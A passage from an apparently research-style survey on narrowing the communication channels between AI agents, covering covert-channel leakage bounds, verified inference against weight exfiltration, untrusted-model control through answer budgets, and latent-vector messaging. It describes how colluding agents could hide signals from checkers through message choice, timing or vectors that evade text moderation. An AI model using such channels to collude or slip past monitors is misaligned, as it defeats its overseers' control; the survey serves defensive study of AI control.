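1. The checker puts the message into one standard form, along with its metadata and any tool call, and rejects anything that the schema doesn't allow. Three fields can appear in six different orders, for example, which is worth 2.6 bits if the sender picks the order and nothing if the checker does.
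2. The message must come with a proof of its origin. The proof ties it to the inputs that the agent was allowed to use, the current version of the rules and a public random number for that turn.
3. The message must contain a short code computed from the messages before it. If someone has changed an earlier message, the code no longer matches.

Suppose some of the agents share a secret that they want to pass on through the record. Tailor proves that over *T* turns the record reveals at most

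(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₜ) + (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ)

bits about it, where the last term in each bracket is for turn *T*. Each *c* is the amount that the permitted content of one turn reveals, given everything in the record so far. Each *r* is an allowance that the operators declare for the channels they haven't fully closed, which Tailor groups into timing, tool calls, the way text divides into tokens, and the agents' effects on their environment. If the content can carry 3 bits a turn and the allowances come to 2, a hundred turns can leak up to 500 bits. The limit on content alone would suggest 300.

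The theorem takes the allowances as given. If operators allowed for timing but forgot the package store, their figure would be too low even though the mathematics was correct. Lampson thought it unlikely that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in an even moderately complex system, and Tailor's protocol doesn't provide one. But the protocol does make operators write down their allowances, so that someone else can spot what they left out.

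The bound also limits only the average amount of information, the measure Smith criticised, so the schema still has to cap the number of different messages.

### Eight valid messages

Tailor also proves a lower bound. If a sender can freely choose among *M* valid messages, its choice can carry log₂ *M* bits, no matter how strictly the checker controls their form. For the agent with eight bug fixes that all pass the tests, *M* = 8, so it can send 3 bits a turn, or 60 bits over twenty turns. Shortening the messages doesn't change this unless it also reduces the number of valid ones.

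A fixed public rule for choosing can remove these 3 bits. The rule might be to sort the eight fixes alphabetically, number them from 0 to 7, divide the public random number by 8 and take the fix whose number is the remainder. If the public number is 21, the remainder is 5, and the checker accepts only fix 5. Anyone who has the list and the public number can work out which fix the agent has to send, so sending it reveals nothing about the agent's secret. *M* is now effectively 1, so the choice carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

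This works only if the agent can't influence the public number or keep asking for new ones until it gets the fix it wants. The agent also mustn't control the list, because if it writes the eight fixes itself, it can leave some out or change how they sort, and so regain some control over which one is picked. The checker would need its own way of finding all the valid options, which is easy for chess moves but very hard for plans written in English.

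The rule also wastes whatever the agent knows about which valid option is best. In the example of the two software libraries, an agent that follows the rule installs the one with the security hole half the time. That is better than letting a hostile agent choose, since it would always install the bad one, but an honest agent that knew about the hole would never install it.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) applies the same idea to single tokens. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses a random number to pick one. If the operators fix the random numbers in advance, a second computer can rerun the model and check that each token matches the expected one. Small differences between computers still leave some freedom in the choice of token. In tests on Qwen3-30B, the check reduced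 the share of the output that could hide stolen data to below 0.5%.

Rinberg and colleagues designed this check to catch someone who has tampered with the computer that runs the model. It does not protect against a model that produces a harmful plan without any tampering, because the copy on the second computer produces the same plan and the outputs match.

### Results and costs

Tailor measured leakage by having a program guess the agents' secret from the record. The program's advantage is how much more often it guesses correctly than a guesser that always names the most likely secret. In the strictest setting, which used fixed, repeatable controls, the advantage was 0.0000, and a rough estimate of the information leaked was 0.06 bits. Tailor also ran the protocol with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the results for five of the six kinds of task.

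| Task | Advantage in guessing the secret | Tasks completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.02 | 92% |
| Group decisions | 0.04 | 98% |
| Tool use | 0.13 | 60% |
| Negotiation | 0.35 | 84% |
| Planning | 0.35 | 67% |

Planning and negotiation usually allow many acceptable messages, so the lower bound predicts that they will leak more.

Tailor also tested a plain schema without any proofs, which gave an average advantage of 0.000, compared with 0.315 for unrestricted messages. These measurements therefore don't show that the proofs reduce leakage beyond what typed messages achieve alone. Tailor argues that the proofs give more assurance against agents that adapt. A program that searched for ways to signal past the checks reached an advantage of only 0.05. But the worst-case estimate of leakage in those tests was 2.585 bits, as much as a free choice from six options can carry, and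 it is hard to see how both figures can be right. All these results need independent replication, because they come from a single-author preprint and the protocol was tested only on a purpose-built test bed.

With full proofs, each turn took a median of 27.5 seconds. At that speed, the hundred agents that together send 1,000 messages an hour would need 7.6 hours of proving for every hour they run, or eight machines working in parallel. Tailor also tested proving only about one turn in six, which would reduce the proving time to 1.3 hours. Turns without a proof took about a third of a millisecond, but operators have to accept the origin of those messages without proof.

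### Removing channels instead of slowing them

Tailor's protocol leaves some channels partly open and adds them to the total. Proctor and Neumann argued in 1992 that designers should remove covert channels, because slowing one usually only postpones the leak. They traced many of these channels to dynamic allocation, under which programs share a resource and each can use whatever the others leave free. A program that gets less processor time than usual can detect that another is busy. Agents that share a model server or a spending limit can detect each other's activity in the same way.

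The simplest alternative is static allocation, which gives each program a fixed share that no other program can borrow, even when the share is idle. Under delayed allocation, a program that handles more secret data may borrow capacity from one that handles less secret data. The lending program always waits the same time for its capacity, so the wait doesn't reveal whether another program borrowed it. Under manual allocation, people adjust the shares using information from outside the system, because a malicious program could have manipulated the load inside it. All three waste some capacity. An operator of agents could use static allocation by giving every agent the same number of tokens per hour and charging for all of them, used or not. Other agents would then learn nothing from the bill or from the load on the server.

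Proctor and Neumann doubted that a practical general-purpose processor could serve several levels of secrecy without covert channels. They proposed giving each level its own processors, which were becoming cheap enough, and connecting the levels only through a few simple devices. One was a disk drive that would let programs read files from less secret levels but not from more secret ones. Nobody had built such a drive, and they weren't certain it was possible. Operators of agents can follow the same plan with ordinary tools by giving each agent its own virtual machine and its own read-only copy of the package store.

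One-way links suit cooperating agents less well. Even a confirmation that a message has arrived sends information back, and Proctor and Neumann accepted that a practical system couldn't provide reliable confirmations without opening a covert channel. Agents that divide up a job need to send back much more than confirmations, so their operators can remove the side channels but not the messages themselves.

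Those messages may be enough to do serious harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, reconsiders Lampson's bill with two capable agents in place of the service and its owner. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging fact in a customer's file rather than any other. But two agents with the same background knowledge can both work out which fact that is, without having to discuss it, and use their only bit to convey it. Schroeder de Witt concludes that a cap on bits limits the harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

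- The sender doesn't choose strategically what to leak.
- The agents have no shared sense of which fact would do the most damage.
- The cap is smaller than the amount of information in that fact.

The last condition is easy to meet when the harm requires a lot of data. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their check would extend the time to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. But if the damaging fact is whether someone has a particular disease, a single bit can reveal it, so the operators would have to remove the channel entirely.

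Schroeder de Witt argues that this is rarely possible with capable agents, because nobody can fully specify their behaviour and they may be able to build channels that no monitor can detect. Undetectable channels matter less if messages are very short, since the methods he cites need messages with plenty of room for variation. The sender's choice among valid messages is harder to deal with, because separate computers and fixed shares do nothing about it. Schroeder de Witt advises designing the system so that whatever the agents can still tell each other isn't enough to cause unacceptable harm.

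## How much useful work can agents do through a narrow channel?

The owners of Yampolskiy's one-bit oracle have a reason to ask for longer answers, and operators of agents likewise have a reason to raise a message limit. If the limit ruins the agents' work, someone will raise it. How long a limit lasts therefore depends on how much it hinders the work, which varies greatly from one job to another.

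### Ten yes-or-no questions

The closest experiment to a low-bandwidth oracle between two models comes from Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. They wanted to reduce the data that leaves a data centre, so that a thief could not hide a stolen model in the traffic. The experiment used two models from Anthropic, the small Haiku 4.5 and the large Opus 4.5:

1. Haiku solves a problem on its own.
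2. Haiku writes ten yes/no questions about its solution, such as whether it has set up an integral correctly.
3. Opus answers each question "yes" or "no".
4. Haiku revises its solution.

Opus sends ten bits. Its full answer to a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, averages 1,083 tokens, or up to about 18,000 bits.

The table shows how many problems Haiku corrected, out of those it first got wrong and Opus got right. In the last column, Haiku answered its own questions, so nothing passed between the models.

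| Test | Problems | Corrected, Opus answering | Corrected, Haiku answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 110 | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 37.3% | 28.1% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 44 | 37.9% | 36.4% |
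| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 7.9% | 6.5% |

With ten bits, Haiku closed 23% to 72% of the gap on the five easier tests and 7% to 38% on the three harder ones. But most of that improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. Opus's answers added only about two percentage points, averaged over the eight tests. The accompanying post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), reports that Opus had answered "yes" to everything in 31% of the corrected problems. In another 37%, it mostly answered "yes" but exposed one or two mistakes.

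Even the two-point difference may overstate the benefit. According to the paper's main text, Opus could see the correct answer, although an appendix attributes the same results to Opus working from its own solutions. In a version where Opus definitely used its own solution and the exchange could stop early, Haiku corrected an average of 22.0% of problems with Opus's answers and 21.9% with its own.

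Sending more bits by asking a hundred questions gave small and inconsistent gains. Better questions helped more. When Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them, Haiku corrected 51.5% of the programs and 13.1% of the Humanity's Last Exam problems. However, this version no longer has a narrow channel, because Opus writes the questions in free text and they can contain hints. When Haiku wrote its own questions, it sometimes checked every step of a solution that had started from the wrong place. On programming problems, it asked about optional extras instead of looking for its bug.

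A small model that can't calculate the first five decimal places of √17 could still find them with 17 yes/no questions. The answer is one of 100,000 numbers between 4 and 5, and each question can halve the range. Rinberg and colleagues argue that no series of yes/no questions could do this, but the small model only has to know how to search. This search wouldn't work for a proof or a long program, which has far too many possible forms, and getting Opus's average response to an AIME problem bit by bit could take 18,000 questions.

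### What an expected answer costs

An answer that the receiver already expects carries less than one bit. If the receiver thought an answer had probability *p*, it carries −log₂ *p* bits. For example, if the receiver thought "yes" was 90% likely, a "yes" carries 0.152 bits and a "no" carries 3.32 bits. The average, weighted by their probabilities, is about 0.47 bits.

A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* proposed using its method to control an untrusted model. A weaker, trusted model does all the work and may consult the untrusted one. The less predictable an answer is to the trusted model, the more of a fixed budget it uses, and software cuts off any answer that would exceed the budget.

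A bound like 2ᵇ × *q* also holds when answers are measured by their surprise. Suppose the trusted model answered its own questions by sampling from its own predictions, and disaster followed with probability *q*′. A series of answers with a total surprise of *s* bits would come up with probability 2⁻ˢ, so the chance of disaster after that series is at most 2ˢ × *q*′. Ten answers of "yes", each 90% likely, have a total surprise of 1.5 bits and multiply the risk by at most 2.9, while ten answers of "no" to the same questions would have a total of 33 bits and could multiply it by ten billion. The software therefore has to cap the total surprise of each exchange rather than the average.

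With a budget of 10 bits and a *q*′ of one in a million, the bound is about 0.001. The operators can learn something about *q*′ by running the trusted model alone, which is easier than finding out what happens when agents receive randomly chosen messages. The bound still grows if one task's answers affect the next, as with any series of messages.

The same commenter had tried letting the trusted model write several possible actions and the untrusted model pick one. Getting ten bits of help from a single pick takes 1,024 candidates, while ten yes/no questions can provide the same amount.

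### Reasoning first and filling in the form afterwards

Typed messages may also make a model reason worse, because it has to write in a fixed format. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported large drops in performance when models had to answer in formats such as JSON, which labels every field. Many researchers blamed constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the format.

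*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested asking for a format separately from enforcing it with software. Six models with downloadable weights averaged 61.5% when they could answer freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the prompt. Three of the four closed models tested lost little or nothing from the request, although enforcing XML, another labelled format, cut one model's mathematics score by 59 points.

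*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by −5.7 to +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) argues that many earlier comparisons were unfair because they changed the prompt or the expected format along with the enforcement. With both held fixed, enforcement matched or improved accuracy across eleven models. The paper also includes a proof. Suppose a model has finished reasoning and gives the right answer a 60% chance, a wrong but valid answer 20%, and unreadable output 20%. Blocking the unreadable output raises the chance of the right answer to 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

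The proof assumes the reasoning stays the same, so it doesn't cover a format that leaves the model less room to reason. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that such formats can sharply reduce accuracy. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems in free text but 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, because it wrote almost no reasoning. Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to put its reasoning into a detailed JSON form, largely because it ran out of tokens. The larger Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy on the same problems. Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME, a difference of seven problems out of 133.

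The researchers mostly agree that the remedy is to let the model reason in free text and then fill in the form. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. In Fan's tests, it recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

An agent can do the same by keeping its reasoning private and sending only the completed form, so a tight limit doesn't have to make the sender much less capable. But the operators have to accept private reasoning that the limit doesn't cover, like the notes that helped keep prices high in Fish and colleagues' experiments. The limit mainly hurts the receiver, which gets a conclusion without the reasons for it.

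### Choosing what to send

A short message can also fail because it contains the wrong information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking an order. One knows which of two connectors the customer wanted, and the other knows which one arrived. If each sends its estimate of the chance that the connectors match, both send "50%" whatever they have seen, so neither learns anything. If one sends the connector type instead, which takes one bit, the other can tell whether they match.

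In a fuller version with several product features, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sending the facts gave it in all 60. But probabilities were enough when three agents each read a separate sensor on the same machine, because the readings were independent once the machine's state was known.

Asking first can save far more. Suppose one agent holds a table of 64 yes/no entries and another needs one of them. If the first agent doesn't know which one, it has to send all 64 bits. But the second agent can ask for the entry in 6 bits and get the answer in 1. With 1,024 entries, asking takes 11 bits in total instead of 1,024.

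Chu and Shen compared two ways for one agent to answer a question from a table held by another, using tables of 16 and 64 entries and a limit of 64 tokens. Two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the agent with the question sent it first, and 74 when the table holder sent whatever rows would fit. A more compact code removed the difference for tables this small. With 1,024 entries, the whole table fitted into 256 tokens, but the receiver answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly until the researchers gave it eight times as much room to reason. Sending a short question first therefore saves the receiver work as well as bandwidth, but only if the agent includes the question, which a smaller Gemma model failed to do in 32 of 50 exchanges.

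Some tasks need more communication however well the agents choose. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, proved how the number of messages grows when agents divide a long input between them:

- Looking up one fact takes a fixed number of messages, because only the agent that has the fact needs to report it.
- Following a chain, such as finding the friend of someone's boss, takes more messages with every link, since a different agent may hold each fact.
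- Keeping track of something that changes, such as a chessboard after a long list of moves, takes more messages as the number of agents grows.

They also proved that if a task needs only a fixed amount of communication, however long the input, then one agent could do it in a fixed number of steps. A group could handle a longer input but would not be fundamentally faster. Operators who add agents to finish sooner should therefore expect the traffic between them to grow.

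### Cutting the messages in a working group

Groups of agents usually send more than they need to. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested removing agents and the links between them. A moderate cut reduced token use by 25% and raised average accuracy on six tests from 89.6% to 90.7%. A deeper cut reduced token use by 43% but lowered accuracy to 88.7%, mostly because the score on a programming test fell by 6.5 points.

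Fewer links can also protect a group from bad members. In *TodyComm* (2026), limiting each agent to one link substantially improved accuracy when four of six agents were adversarial. *SafeSieve* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) saved 12% to 28% of tokens by removing unhelpful links, and prompt injection then lowered accuracy by only 1.2%.

Sending more messages also has diminishing returns. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of message density, so each doubling of density added about the same amount of success. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) found that the number of messages in coding teams grew with the square of the team's size, mostly because each pair made contact once, and that messages got shorter as teams grew.

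These results support modest cuts, but the messages are still far longer than 5 bits. The largest saving comes from S²-MAD, a debate system that lets only new points through. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) cites it as cutting token use by up to 94.5% with little loss of accuracy. A 1,000-token exchange cut by that much still has 55 tokens, which can carry over 900 bits.

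### Sending vectors instead of words

Other researchers are making the channel much wider through latent communication, in which the sender passes on vectors instead of text. These vectors are long lists of numbers that a language model uses internally to represent text and pick each token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can carry 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much.

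*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) merges one model's cache, the vectors it has stored from its input, into another model's cache. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduces LatentMAS, in which agents work together entirely through vectors, without extra training. Both papers report better accuracy and efficiency than exchanging text. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) uses a smaller translator between models that have read different things, and reports a 23% improvement in exactly correct answers and an exchange 8.5 times as fast as one in text.

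It is less clear how much of this capacity the agents use. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) notes that researchers have judged these methods mainly by task scores, which can improve even if the receiver ignores most of the message. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether the messages contain less structure than their size suggests. KITE, from *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), sends the cache from only one of the model's layers. But a guarantee against a hostile sender has to be based on what the channel could carry, even if honest agents use a small part of it.

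A person can't read these messages. *LatentLens* (2026) warns that errors can spread between agents without leaving a trace in text, and *LatBridge* (2026) warns that text moderation tools may miss what the vectors contain. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) suggests that someone could use such a channel to bypass language-based safety measures, and offers charts to make the vectors more transparent. A chart may show that two messages differ, but an inspector would also need to know what the difference means.

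Sharing a cache would also undo the separation that typed messages provide. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a receiver that gets the sender's full cache can continue as if it had read the sender's input itself. If that input was a stranger's bug report with a hidden instruction, the receiver has in effect read the instruction too. A limit on the number of bits would prevent this, but a schema might not, because a list of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers is a valid typed message.

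Agents can't normally switch to vectors by themselves, because someone has to connect the models' internals. The pressure to switch comes from developers who want faster and cheaper systems.

### Jobs that fit and jobs that don't

Checking suits a narrow channel because a reviewer can reply "pass" or "fail" in one bit, although the channel is narrow in only one direction, since the reviewer has to see the work. Voting also fits, especially when votes are short. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out that a reader with limited room can take in messages from fewer agents if each message is longer. Routing a task to one of 50 specialists takes 5.6 bits. The shopping and calendar assistants that lost nothing from typed messages did similar work.

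Joint design is hard to do through a narrow channel. Two agents that each write half of a program have to agree on what the halves will pass to each other, what to call it and what to do when something fails. A schema can offer only choices that someone has already thought of, and much of design consists of finding new ones. Deeper cuts to messages hurt programming most, and typed bug reports reduced the number of fixes by about a third. Operators can avoid some of these problems by having one agent write the whole design while the others only check it or vote on it, but they then lose the time that dividing the work would have saved.

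Explaining something also takes more bits, unless the receiver already knows most of it. If a reviewer and a programmer share a list of 32 common faults, the reviewer can identify one of them in 5 bits. Describing a fault that isn't on the list takes at least a sentence.
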